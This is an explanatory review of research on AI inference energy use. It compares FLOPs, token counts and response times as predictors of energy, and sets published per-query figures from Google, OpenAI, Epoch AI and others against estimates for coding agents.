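Researchers who shrink models for use on ordinary computers often look for designs with the fewest FLOPs. Barba Roque, Cruz and Panichella (2026), in *Beyond FLOPs*, tested whether this saves energy. They used a search method called MORPH to train many small copies of GraphCodeBERT, a model for analysing computer code, either to spot duplicated code or to predict security flaws. They ran each model 20 times and measured the energy used by the processor and graphics chip of a desktop-class machine.

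For predicting security flaws, models with more FLOPs tended to use more energy, and the association was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0000006). There were outliers, though. One model with 5.27 billion FLOPs used 11,945 joules, while another with 1.16 billion used 41,122. For spotting duplicated code, there was no significant association (p = 0.17). One model with 0.20 billion FLOPs used 8,001 joules, while another with 2.4 billion used 4,423.

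The number of layers may explain the contrast. It varied in the security set, where it had the strongest association with energy, but every model in the duplicate-code set had a single layer. Layers run one after another, so adding more increases time as well as FLOPs. A wider layer does more operations in parallel, and a large chip may have spare capacity for them.

Barba Roque and colleagues then made MORPH search for low predicted energy instead of low FLOPs. For detecting duplicate code, median energy fell from 5,356 joules to 3,605, although the chosen models used more FLOPs. For detecting security flaws, the change made no significant difference. Both tasks classify code rather than write it, and the chosen models are only about 3 megabytes. With models that small, a powerful chip's fixed power draw probably matters much more than it would with a commercial chatbot.

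*FLOPs vs Real Work* (Barba Roque and Cruz, 2026), a related replication, measured running time, which affects energy because chips draw power for as long as they run. It timed convolutional layers, the building blocks of many image-recognition models, on an Nvidia RTX 4090, varying the layers' shapes while keeping the FLOPs constant. Running time rose steadily as the layer's filter grew and the image shrank, so FLOPs alone did not determine it. In other tests, layers whose number of output channels was a multiple of four ran 17% to 20% faster than layers with neighbouring channel counts.

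Earlier researchers had proposed a formula to correct FLOPs for such effects, based on measurements on a laptop chip. In Barba Roque and Cruz's replication on a newer chip, the formula worked in a few cases but usually predicted times that were much too short. They could not tell how much of the error came from the change of chip, because the original researchers had not published all the details of their method. Barba Roque and Cruz tested neither language models nor energy use, but their results support the wider warning in *The Efficiency Misnomer* against relying on a few indicators of cost. Yang and Armour, who measured the energy use of language models on full benchmark runs, also say that FLOPs do not uniquely determine energy.

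### When energy and FLOPs part

Engineers have many ways to reduce the energy of a request without changing its FLOPs, and some that increase its FLOPs.

Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data the chip has to read, and the H100 can do 8-bit arithmetic faster, but the number of multiplications and additions in the model's main tables stays the same. Chung and colleagues found that the effect on energy depended on batch size. In batches of 8 to 16 requests, the 8-bit version used more energy in all seven comparisons, with a median increase of 30%. In batches of 65 to 256 requests, it used less in 11 of 12 comparisons, with a median saving of 11%. Converting numbers between formats takes extra work, and a small batch leaves too much of the chip idle to benefit from the faster arithmetic.

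Capping the power a chip draws can change the energy a request uses without changing its FLOPs. A lower cap slows the chip, so it draws its fixed power for longer, but it also keeps the chip below its highest speeds, where power rises faster than performance. Energy per request is therefore lowest at an intermediate cap. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *The Joule Point*, tested 20 models on several Nvidia chips and found that the best cap for large chips was 43% to 46% of rated power. It reduced energy by about 30%, and each request took about 1.2 times as long. Only one of the 20 workloads was a language model, writing tokens from a cache already in memory, and most of the rest were image models, so the saving for a busy chatbot may differ.

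In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters drafts four tokens for a model with 8 billion, and the large model accepts two of them and adds one of its own. Together, the models do about 1.8 times as much arithmetic as the large model would need to write the three tokens alone, but they read half as much weight data from memory. Fernandez and colleagues found that speculative decoding saved up to 29% of the energy at batch sizes of 16 or less. At a batch size of 128, it used 26% more energy because the arithmetic units were already busy and the wasted drafts added to their work.

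Splitting a model across several chips barely changes the FLOPs, but it can raise or lower energy use. When Fernandez and colleagues split Llama 3.1 8B across four chips for a single request, the answer came 61% sooner but used 55% more energy. Chung and colleagues cut energy by 68% when they moved OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B from one H100 to two. The model nearly filled a single chip's memory, so one chip could serve only 64 requests at once, while two could serve 2,048.

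At the same response speed, the newer B200 chip used a median of 35% less energy than the H100 for language models. The difference ranged from 82% less to 53% more, so a single correction for the newer chip would be wrong for many models.

For mixture-of-experts models, counting only active parameters improves the energy estimate but doesn't make it exact. Qwen 3 30B A3B does about a tenth as much weight arithmetic per token as Qwen 3 32B, which uses all its parameters for every token, but Chung and colleagues measured only 3.56 times less energy. The larger Qwen 3 235B A22B has only 22 billion active parameters, so it does less arithmetic than the 32B model, but it used more energy per token because it needed several chips to hold all its weights. In tests by Fernandez and colleagues, a mixture-of-experts model used up to 54% more energy than a conventional one with about as many active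 parameters, mainly because the software for the expert layers was slower.

### Comparisons that FLOPs can support

FLOPs predict energy best when comparing models of different sizes from one family, run on the same chip, software and workload. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports energy for Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each reading 64 tokens and writing 256. Energy rose almost linearly with the number of parameters (R² = 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit). Decode, the stage that generates output, used most of the energy, and its speed is limited by memory access. But doubling the parameters within a family roughly doubles both the FLOPs and the data read from memory, so FLOPs can predict energy well even when arithmetic isn't its main cause.

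The 0.998 figure comes from models whose sizes differ by a factor of 28, and the fitted line need not pass through zero. So the smallest models may use more energy per FLOP than the largest, because the chip's fixed power accounts for a larger share of their total energy use.

FLOPs also predict prefill energy reasonably well, especially for prompts of thousands of tokens that the server has not cached, because the chip's arithmetic units are busy and the SIMPLE law's prefill term grows in step with the weight arithmetic. An analyst who knows the chip but not how the provider runs it can make an optimistic estimate from FLOPs by assuming the chip runs at its rated speed and power. This estimate is close to the best case at the default power setting, though a well-run service could use less energy by capping the chip's power.

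Even small differences in energy between model families can be hard to predict. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* compares its fuller estimator, which includes memory, with another group's measurements for requests of 500 input and 500 output tokens. The estimator gives 0.171 watt-hours for both of two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. The measurements were 0.179 and 0.233 watt-hours, a difference of 30%, although the models' FLOP counts differ by about 3%.

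## Do token counts or response times predict energy better?

Customers usually can't count a commercial model's FLOPs, but they can see on the bill how many tokens each request used, and they can time the response. For a customer comparing requests to one model, token counts predict energy better, because response time also depends on how many other requests share the chips. An operator who knows a machine's power draw and batch size can predict energy very well from response time. Neither measure is reliable for comparing different models.

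### Token counts across 86 models

When the hardware stays the same, energy use can rise closely with token count. In *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), a study of small models on five hardware set-ups, time and energy both rose roughly in line with total tokens on each.

Yang and Armour tested how well token counts predict energy use across different models. They measured 86 open-weight checkpoints (released sets of parameters) with 0.8 to 400 billion parameters, published between July 2024 and August 2026. They treated the reasoning and non-reasoning modes of a checkpoint as separate configurations, which gave 134 in all. The tests used seven benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and tool use. The six platforms ranged from a desktop graphics card to a server with eight H100s, and each model ran only on machines with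 enough memory for it.

Yang and Armour measured only the energy used by the AI chips. They kept each server full by sending 1.5 times as many requests as it would accept at once, and they discarded the first 10% and last 15% of each run, when batches were filling or emptying. Their results therefore describe busy servers. When they served seven of the configurations one request at a time, energy per token was 6.6 times as high on average.

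The number of tokens a model generated predicted its energy use better than the number of parameters it used per token. The rank correlation with energy use was 0.70 to 0.79 for tokens, depending on the platform, and only 0.28 to 0.52 for parameters, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Ranking models by tokens still put 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50% for guessing.

Token counts mispredict energy because energy is the number of tokens multiplied by the energy per token, and the correlation between the two was close to zero. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles of configurations, token counts differed by a factor of 6 to 14 and energy per token by a factor of 3 to 10. Token counts also seem to predict energy better than they do because reasoning models write far more tokens than the others, and this difference produces much of the association. Among reasoning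 configurations alone, or among the rest, energy per token mattered about as much as the number of tokens.

Two of Google's open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E2B, generated almost the same number of tokens on the same graphics card, but Gemma 3 12B used 23 times as much energy. It uses 12 billion parameters per token and Gemma 4 E2B uses about 2 billion, so multiplying tokens by parameters would predict only a sixfold difference.

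Errors of this size affect which models a buyer would choose. For each platform, Yang and Armour listed the configurations that no other configuration beat on both benchmark score and energy. Only 10 of the 25 entries across these lists remained when they replaced energy with token counts. The token-based lists left out Gemma 4 26B A4B, which writes many tokens but uses little energy on each, and included Qwen 3 235B A22B, which writes relatively few tokens at about 3 joules each.

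Rankings by measured energy hardly changed between machines. Yang and Armour ran the same configurations on four platforms with about 96 gigabytes of usable memory, and the rank correlation with their reference machine was 0.99 on each of the others, although total energy differed by a factor of up to 2.2. This partly supports simple proxies, because an analyst who doesn't know which chip a provider uses may still be able to rank its models from measurements on another chip. But the configurations differed widely in energy use, so even with a correlation of 0.99, models with similar energy use could rank differently on different machines. Yang and Armour also kept all the machines full, and providers may not run every model at the same load.

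### Reasoning and long answers

Yang and Armour compared 44 pairs of configurations, each pair using the same model with reasoning on and off. Reasoning multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average. The median benchmark score rose by 4.5 points, but in eight pairs the score fell. Some of those models reached the token limit before finishing their answers, because the benchmarks capped answers at 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and reasoning raised the share of cut-off answers from 3% to 17%.

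Reasoning increases energy use by more than it increases token counts. When Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B on conversation and on science questions, the science answers were 11 times as long but used 23 times as much energy (2,192 joules against 95). This gap is wider than the 3.7-fold gap Yang and Armour found, partly because Chung and colleagues compared different tasks, while Yang and Armour used the same questions with and without reasoning.

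The last tokens of a long answer also use more energy than the first. Yang and Armour reran four reasoning configurations with output limits of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Energy per token in the final 8,000-token stretch was 2.0 to 4.9 times as high as in the first.

The main reason is again the growing KV cache, which cut the number of answers the server could run at once to between 19% and 37% of its initial level. The chips drew 78% to 94% of their initial power but produced tokens at 19% to 46% of their initial speed. Energy per token is power divided by speed, so a chip that draws 85% of its initial power while producing tokens at 30% of its initial speed uses 2.8 times as much energy per token. Shorter answers also finish first, which can leave the late tokens in smaller batches.

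Energy per token can rise in long answers even when the batch doesn't shrink. Vellaisamy and colleagues held the batch at 16 requests while Llama 3.1 8B wrote answers of different lengths on an Nvidia H200. Energy per token averaged 0.55 joules for answers of 128 tokens and 2.36 joules for answers of 8,192 tokens, because each step had more cache to read. They ran the model with a general-purpose library instead of dedicated serving software, so the increase may be smaller on a commercial service. Still, assuming a fixed energy per token will tend to underestimate the energy used by long answers relative to medium ones.

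### Energy per token and energy per request

Very short answers have the opposite problem: their energy per token is high because few tokens share the cost of reading the prompt. Vellaisamy and colleagues separate the two effects by splitting a batch's energy into a fixed part and a part that grows with the answer:

Energy of a batch = fixed energy + output tokens per request × energy per decode step

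The fixed part covers prefill and decode setup. Each decode step then generates one token for every request in the batch. In one test, an H200 ran Llama 3.2 1B on 16 requests at a time, each with 4,096 input tokens.

| Output tokens per request | Energy of the batch (joules) | Energy per request (joules) | Energy per output token (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,190 | 74 | 7.46 |
| 512 | 5,930 | 371 | 0.72 |

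A straight line through these two measurements gives a fixed energy of about 1,100 joules and about 9.4 joules for each decode step. With answers of 10 tokens, the batch writes 160 tokens, and the fixed energy comes to 6.8 joules per token. With answers of 512 tokens, it writes 8,192 tokens, and the fixed energy comes to 0.13 joules per token. The decode steps use about 0.6 joules per token in both cases. The longer answers therefore use a tenth as much energy per token, but five times as much per request.

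The straight line is approximate. When Vellaisamy and colleagues fitted it to three answer lengths for other settings, the error for the shortest answers reached 39%. It also fails for answers of thousands of tokens, because energy per step rises as the cache grows.

Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues found that a single model's energy use per output token can vary by a factor of up to 33, depending on the lengths of the input and output. Efficiency was highest for short to moderate inputs with medium-length outputs and dropped sharply for long inputs or very short outputs.

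Joules per token can thus make a provider look more efficient when its answers get longer, even though its electricity use goes up. A forecaster who multiplies energy per token by the number of tokens will get the right total only if the mix of request lengths has not changed since the energy was measured.

Energy per request avoids that problem, but it does not show whether the longer answer was worth having. Vellaisamy and colleagues also gave reasoning models limits of 64, 256 and 1,024 reasoning tokens. On 500 mathematics problems, raising the limit for Qwen 3 8B from 64 to 1,024 increased its accuracy from 26.0% to 68.8% on an H100, and its energy per request from 317 to 2,351 joules. On science questions, the same change raised accuracy from 90% to 94% and multiplied energy by 4.3. The highest limit gave the best accuracy in every test, but never the most correct answers per joule.

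### Cached tokens

Token-based energy estimates for AI agents depend mainly on which tokens the analyst counts. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, covering 42 sessions and 993 million tokens. Input read from the server's cache made up 94.8% of the tokens and output made up 0.4%, or about 260 cached tokens read for each token written.

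Vartziotis and colleagues then used four methods to estimate the energy of a typical request with 804 tokens of fresh input, 153,355 cached tokens and 389 tokens of output. The first was EcoLogits, an existing estimator that counts only output tokens. The other three used their own estimator, which also counts fresh input, with cached tokens treated as free, as text that the chip rereads from memory for each new token, or as new text that needs full prefill.

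| Treatment of input tokens | Estimated facility energy (watt-hours) |
|---|---|
| Ignore all input (EcoLogits) | 0.71 |
| Count fresh input, treat cached tokens as free | 0.66 |
| Count fresh input and the reading of cached tokens | 11.5 |
| Treat cached tokens as fresh input | 30.1 |

The EcoLogits estimate for the whole ten weeks is about 10 kilowatt-hours, and the estimate that includes cache reading is about 250. Nobody metered the energy, so the 25-fold gap is a difference between two estimates. The larger figure depends mostly on the energy used to read very long caches, and Vartziotis and colleagues' method has been checked only against uncached requests with 500 tokens of input and 500 of output. They also had to assume the sizes of Anthropic's models.

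The direction of the difference is easier to trust than its size, because measurements on open-weight models have also found that reading a long cache uses a lot of energy. Studies of agents that count only output, as Ruf and colleagues did for bug fixing, may therefore leave out most of the energy. The error also grows as work continues. In the longer sessions, the cached text per call grew from about 70,000 tokens in the first tenth to 372,000 in the last, while output per call stayed roughly constant, so an estimate based only on output would show no increase per call. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting each task with an empty context would have cut the energy by about 60%.

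Customers can avoid part of this error because providers usually list fresh input, cached input and output separately on the bill. But the agent's own logs may be incomplete. In these records, the main conversation's log included only the last call made by each subagent (a helper that the agent gives a task), so it undercounted the subagents' tokens by a factor of ten. Correcting this changed the energy estimate by only about 5%, because subagents did a small share of the work.

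### Shorter prompts, longer answers

If energy use rose with the number of input tokens, shortening prompts would save energy. Warren Johnson tested this in *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* by sending commercial models prompts on coding, mathematics and general knowledge, some at full length and others cut by software to 70%, 50% or 30% of their original length. The experiment included models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic, but the published comparison covers only OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat.

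| Share of the prompt kept | Estimated energy, DeepSeek-Chat | Estimated energy, GPT-4o-mini | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | baseline | baseline | 26.0% |
| 70% | +257% | +2.4% | 1.5% |
| 50% | +753% | −26% | 0.1% |
| 30% | +2,140% | +22% | 0.2% |

DeepSeek-Chat's answers to the shortest prompts averaged 798 tokens instead of 21. GPT-4o-mini's answers stayed between 20 and 39 tokens, so its estimated energy changed much less. The right-hand column shows that the compressed prompts were almost useless for these tasks. A gentler compression method that preserved the meaning might not lengthen the answers.

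Johnson had no access to the providers' machines, so Johnson estimated energy with a formula based on token counts. The simplified version counts each output token as four input tokens, and its estimate grows with the square root of the model's size. In local tests on two open-weight models, the formula's average error was about 35%. The published totals also look far too small. By the simplified formula, a model with only 1 billion parameters would use about 36 joules to read a 120-token prompt and write 20 tokens, but Johnson lists 0.0066 joules for a request to GPT-4o-mini. The absolute values are therefore unusable, and the percentages are at best a rough guide.

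The experiment can't show whether tokens predict energy, because the formula takes tokens as its input. But it shows that cutting input tokens can increase output tokens, and that the effect differs between models. A customer who checks only prompt length would miss the increase, although the output tokens on the bill would show it.

### Response time

Energy is average power multiplied by time, so if a chip's power draw is constant, a job's energy is proportional to how long it takes. Part of the draw is constant, because a chip with a model loaded uses power even when it has no work to do. This idle power accounted for a median of 52% of the energy in the runs where Vellaisamy and colleagues measured it.

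Response time predicts energy well when the chip and the workload stay the same. *Towards Green AI* (Basta, 2026) compared ten ways of storing a model's parameters in fewer bits, using five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four types of Nvidia chip. Energy closely tracked running time, and Basta concluded that making a model faster is a reliable way to reduce its footprint in practice. An operator choosing between such methods can compare their running times instead of measuring their energy use.

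Krupp and colleagues tried to extend this to models that customers can reach only through a provider. They chose two Mistral models, one with 7 billion parameters and NeMo with 12 billion, because Mistral both publishes the parameters and sells access to the models. They ran 100 prompts ten times through Mistral's service and on six types of Nvidia chip in their own laboratory, in batches of eight. They assumed that a busy chip draws roughly constant power.

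Mistral's service took about as long per token as the laboratory's H100 and H200 chips when running NeMo, and slightly longer when running the smaller model. Krupp and colleagues treated one version of the H100 as representative and estimated that the 100 prompts used about 100 watt-hours on the smaller model and 204 on NeMo. They conclude that time per token is a "reasonable proxy" for energy.

Their results don't test that conclusion directly, since they had no energy readings from Mistral's servers. They used response time only to choose a likely chip, and estimated energy by multiplying the number of tokens by the energy per token measured in the laboratory. Their laboratory data show that response time can be misleading when the chip is unknown. For the smaller model, one version of Nvidia's older A100 took 85% longer per token than the H200 but used 9% less energy, because it runs at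 much lower power (it is rated at 250 watts, against 700 for the H200).

Yang and Armour similarly found that Nvidia's GB10, a chip for small desktop computers, took much longer than their reference graphics card but used 38% to 47% less accelerator energy. The advantage disappeared when they counted the GB10's whole package, including its processor and memory. An energy estimate based on time therefore also depends on which components the power figure covers.

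A customer who knows the chip and the response time still can't work out a request's energy use without knowing how many other requests the chip is serving. Suppose a chip draws 700 watts and answers one request alone in one second, using 700 joules. If it serves 32 requests together in four seconds, it uses 2,800 joules, or about 88 per request. Each answer takes four times as long but uses about an eighth of the energy. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review of research on saving energy, cites a study in which continuous batching cut measured energy per token by a factor of 42 while generation took 3.6 times as long. The review finds that methods such as routing and caching usually reduce both energy use and response time, but that batching tends to reduce energy use while lengthening response time.

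Waiting in a queue lengthens a request's response time, though no work is done on the request during the wait. Krupp and colleagues spread their calls over the day to capture busy periods, but their method assumes that the chip's computing time accounts for almost all of the response time.

Even an operator who controls the machine can be misled by response times when splitting a model across several chips. *EnergyLens* (Palladino, Palermo and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of chips, batch size and answer length for several models on Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware. In over 20% of the configurations tested, the fastest setting was not the one that used the least energy.

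How the model is divided across chips explains much of the difference. In tensor parallelism, all the chips work on each layer at the same time and constantly exchange results. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds different layers and may wait while the others work. For two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, pipeline parallelism did not increase speed but noticeably reduced energy use, which Palladino and colleagues attribute to chips using less power while they wait. Tensor parallelism across two chips made the larger models faster but used more energy than neighbouring settings.

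Energy still mostly followed response time. Splitting each layer across four chips cut response time by 60% to 64% and energy by 67% to 71% for the larger models. Time was also a good guide to energy when the researchers knew the power draw. They tested whether an earlier method, which predicts response time and multiplies it by power, could pick which of two ways of splitting a model would use less energy. For Mistral 7B, the method chose correctly in 96.0% of pairs with the measured power for each setting, but in only 66.9% with one average power for all of them. An operator can read the power from the chips' own sensors, but a customer timing a commercial service has to assume it.

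## How much energy does a request use in real deployments, and why do the figures differ?

Providers can measure the power their own machines draw, but few publish the figures. For ordinary chat, the public figures are mainly one that Google metered, one that OpenAI gave without explanation, and several that outsiders calculated. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculated the energy of a ChatGPT query from its FLOPs. Felipe Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft, in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, based their estimate on the speed of fully loaded servers. Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, based theirs on the speed that customers see.

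| Source | Request | Equipment counted | Method | Watt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues (Google) | Median Gemini text prompt, length undisclosed | AI chips, host computers, idle machines, cooling and power losses | Power readings across Google's fleet | 0.24 |
| OpenAI | Average ChatGPT query, length undisclosed | Not stated | Not stated | 0.34 |
| Epoch AI | GPT-4o, short prompt, 500 output tokens | AI chips, host computers, cooling and power losses | Calculation from FLOPs | 0.3 |
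| Oviedo and colleagues | Models above 200 billion parameters, median of 300 output tokens | As for Epoch AI | Calculation from benchmark speeds | 0.31 |
| Oviedo and colleagues | The same models, median of 5,000 output tokens | As for Epoch AI | Calculation from benchmark speeds | 3.9 |
| Jegham and colleagues | GPT-4o, 100 input and 300 output tokens | As for Epoch AI | Calculation from public response speeds | 0.42 |
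| Jegham and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens | As for Epoch AI | Calculation from public response speeds | 29 |
| Jegham and colleagues | OpenAI's o3, 10,000 input and 1,500 output tokens | As for Epoch AI | Calculation from public response speeds | 39 |

The five figures for ordinary chat differ by at most a factor of 1.8. The figures for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3 are roughly a hundred times higher.

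### Google's measurement and OpenAI's figure

Elsworth and colleagues began by listing every model behind the Gemini app, including the supporting models that rank answers and route prompts. They identified the machines that ran those models and read the power at the machines' power supplies, with separate readings for the AI chips and for the host computer. They also recorded how long each machine was assigned to a model and how much of that time it sat idle. The energy then follows in four steps:

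- Total energy = machine power × assigned time × PUE
- Overhead energy = machine power × assigned time × (PUE − 1)
- Idle energy = idle power × idle time
- Active energy = total energy − overhead energy − idle energy

They split the active energy between chips and host in proportion to the power each draws. They then divide every part of the energy by the number of prompts, over a day or longer, to get the energy per prompt. The table shows the result for May 2025.

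| Component | Watt-hours per prompt | Running total | Running total ÷ chip energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active AI chips | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 0.20 | 1.4 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.22 | 1.6 |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 | 0.24 | 1.7 |

Most of the gap between chip energy and total energy comes from the host computers. Google's data centres have an average PUE of 1.09, so cooling and power conversion add only about 9% to the energy the computing equipment uses.

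Other operators may need a different factor from Google's 1.7. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a server with two Nvidia chips and found that the chips used only 55% to 59% of its power, not counting cooling for the building. In Google's accounts, the chips' share is 70% when only active chips and their hosts are counted. Luo and colleagues' server has two powerful processors for two AI chips, which probably explains part of the difference. Multiplying their chip readings by 1.7 would give a figure below, or barely equal to, what the server alone used.

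Elsworth and colleagues also calculated the figure as many benchmarks do, counting only the active chips in the 10% of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. That gave 0.10 watt-hours, 2.4 times less than the full figure. Counting only the active chips accounts for a factor of about 1.7. Choosing the best sites accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4, which is a real difference in energy between sites.

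Google's median of 0.24 watt-hours is the average energy per prompt for a single model. Google's team ranked its models by that average and reported the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. If 60% of prompts went to a small model averaging 0.2 watt-hours, 30% to a larger one at 0.5 and 10% to a reasoning model at 5, this method would give 0.2 watt-hours, but the average over all prompts would be 0.77. Elsworth and colleagues preferred the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, and that share varies over time. Multiplying 0.24 watt-hours by the number of Gemini prompts would therefore probably underestimate the total, by an amount nobody outside Google can calculate. The paper doesn't disclose the length of the median prompt or the model that answered it.

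OpenAI's figure comes from a June 2025 blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman. He called it an average but did not say whether OpenAI had measured or estimated it, what equipment it covered or how long the query was. If it is a true average, long requests raise it more than they raise Google's median, so the two companies' services may differ by more or less than the figures do.

Both companies appear to count only the energy used to run their models. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, Epoch AI, 2026) gives about 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, which includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

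### Estimates built from chip speed

Epoch AI estimated that a 500-token answer from GPT-4o uses 0.29 watt-hours. It assumed that the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, so the answer takes 100 trillion FLOPs, which an H100 would finish in 0.1 seconds at its rated speed. It also assumed that chips in service reach 10% of that speed, so the answer takes one second of chip time. Each chip, with its share of the server and the data center, can draw up to 1,500 watts. At 70% of that power, one second uses 1,050 joules, or 0.29 watt-hours.

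Outsiders cannot check Epoch AI's assumption that chips run at 10% of full speed, which it supported partly with prices. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, Llama 3.1 405B would cost about 22 cents per million tokens with the chips at full speed. Providers charged an average of $3.50 per million output tokens. Epoch AI treated the gap as evidence that chips run far below full speed, assuming that competition leaves providers no profit. If providers do make a profit, the chips run faster than Epoch AI inferred from the prices and use less energy per token. With other plausible inputs, the energy estimate ranges from about 0.1 to 4 watt-hours.

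An older figure of about 3 watt-hours, which Vanderbauwhede used, is ten times higher than Epoch AI's, mostly because of different assumptions about query length and hardware. It came from a 2023 article by Alex de Vries, who relied on an industry estimate with 4,000 input and 2,000 output tokens per query and assumed older chips running at full power. Epoch AI's own estimate rises to 2.5 watt-hours for a prompt of 10,000 tokens and almost 40 for one of 100,000, if the server has to process the whole prompt from scratch.

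Oviedo and colleagues avoid guessing how far chips fall below their rated speed. They use Nvidia's published benchmarks for open-weight models, which report how many tokens a server produces per second when it is full of requests. Their formula is:

Energy per query = server power × output tokens ÷ tokens per second × PUE

A server with eight H100s can draw 10.2 kilowatts, and the researchers assume it averages about 70% of that, or 7.1 kilowatts. If the server produces 2,300 tokens a second for all its users together, a 300-token answer takes up 0.13 seconds of its time. At a PUE of 1.2, the answer uses 0.31 watt-hours. At 230 tokens a second, the same answer would use 3.1 watt-hours.

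Oviedo and colleagues ran the calculation 10,000 times with randomly drawn values for power, PUE and answer length. For three models above 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 watt-hours, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.16 and 0.60. Google's and OpenAI's figures both fall in that range, but this is weak confirmation because the top of the range is nearly four times the bottom and neither company disclosed the length of its requests.

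### Why laboratory figures run high

Throughput also explains why Oviedo and colleagues find that widely cited figures overstate production energy by 4 to 20 times. The AI Energy Score, a public benchmark that sends a model one request at a time, without batching, measured 1.72 watt-hours per query for Llama 3.1 70B. Oviedo and colleagues lower this to 1.01 because they assume commercial servers use 8-bit numbers. They estimate 0.09 for the same model on a full server, about an eleventh of the adjusted figure. The International Energy Agency's estimates, which also leave out batching, are about 20 times theirs for Mixtral 8x22B and about 4 times theirs for DeepSeek-R1.

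The laboratory machines did use that much energy per answer, but the figure does not apply to a busy service, where many users share the power of one server. Measurements that include batching support this explanation. The ML.ENERGY benchmark puts the chips' energy for Llama 3.1 70B at about 0.04 watt-hours per query on a comparable basis.

However, assuming that servers are full lowers the estimated energy per query. When Oviedo and colleagues estimate the energy used by a billion queries a day, they multiply by 1.31 to allow for uneven demand, spare machines and networking. The total is 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 watt-hours per query, more than twice their headline median. Only part of the increase comes from this adjustment. The rest comes from long answers, which raise the average to about 0.56 watt-hours before the adjustment. If a tenth of the queries have a median of 5,000 output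 tokens, the average rises to 1.7 watt-hours.

The figure for long answers is probably too low because Oviedo and colleagues had benchmark speeds only for answers of up to 4,000 tokens and assumed the same speed for longer ones. Yang and Armour found that energy per token rises steeply late in long answers. Oviedo and colleagues also fixed the input at 500 tokens, which suits a typed question better than a long document.

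### Estimates built from response speed

Jegham and colleagues estimated how much energy closed models use per request as companies serve them. They calculated how long an answer takes from each model's delay before the first token and its speed in tokens per second, which they took from public tests. They multiplied that time by the power they attributed to one request.

That power estimate depends on guesses about the hardware. For models they class as large, including GPT-4o, they assume that eight requests share a server with eight H100-type chips, which draws around half its maximum power of 10.2 kilowatts. Each request therefore accounts for about 640 watts. With a PUE of 1.12, a two-second answer uses about 0.4 watt-hours, close to their figure for a short GPT-4o query.

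Like any estimate from response time, this one depends on the batch size, which customers can't see. Jegham and colleagues assumed eight requests per batch because providers keep delays short, which they think suggests batches below 16. If a batch held 64 requests and ran at the same speed, the energy per request would be about eight times lower.

The problem affects Jegham and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o with its smaller sibling, GPT-4o mini. The smaller model ran slower than GPT-4o, and slower on OpenAI's service than on Microsoft's. They concluded that OpenAI ran it on older A100 chips, and so calculated that it uses about 20% more energy than GPT-4o on long queries. They supported this with a statistical test on their calculated energy figures, which already depend on the speed and the assumed chip. The test can confirm that the two services run at different speeds, but it can't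 identify the chips, because a provider could also slow a small model by giving each user a smaller share of a newer machine.

Their highest figures are harder still to interpret. They estimate that a short query with 300 output tokens uses 23.8 watt-hours on DeepSeek-R1, or about 105 seconds at the assumed power, and 3.5 watt-hours on DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is built on. R1's extra time probably includes generating reasoning tokens beyond the 300, but some of it may be time in a queue, which uses almost no energy. Oviedo and colleagues estimate 10.6 watt-hours for DeepSeek-R1 when the median output is 5,000 tokens.

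Their data reflect the services that customers use, including delays and differences between hosts that a benchmark on an ideal server misses. Oviedo and colleagues can show how much energy a well-run server would use for an open-weight model, but not how heavily any company loads its servers. Neither approach can establish how much energy a particular closed model uses.

### What a coding agent adds

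In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) examined the logs of his own work with Claude Code. His median session had 592,000 tokens and 24 requests. He typed five of them, and the agent sent the rest to return the results of tools such as file searches. He estimated that the session used 41 watt-hours, 138 times the usual figure of 0.3 for a chat query, and that a median working day used 1,300 watt-hours.

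Couch had token counts but no energy readings, so he started from Epoch AI's figure of 40 watt-hours for a prompt of 100,000 tokens. He divided that energy between token types in proportion to Anthropic's prices, which were five times as high for output as for fresh input, and a tenth as high for cached input as for fresh input. This gives 1,950 watt-hours per million output tokens, 390 per million fresh input tokens and 39 per million cached input tokens. He calls this use of prices "pretty silly", since prices reflect business strategy as well as cost. Starting from Epoch AI's figure for a short query instead would cut every rate to less than a third and the session to under 12 watt-hours.

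*The real energy use of agentic AI* (Zeke Hausfather, The Climate Brink, 2026) covers eight weeks of heavier use. Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that this used 170 kilowatt-hours (range 70 to 330), or about 150 watt-hours per prompt. At the usual per-prompt figures for chat, the same prompts would have used about 0.3 kilowatt-hours. His median session used about 600 watt-hours, nearly 15 times as much as Couch's.

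Most of the gap in energy use between Hausfather's and Couch's sessions comes from the number of tokens. Hausfather's median session had around ten million, 17 times as many as Couch's. Their estimates of energy per token are close to each other, but differ much more from the two that Vartziotis and colleagues made for one engineer.

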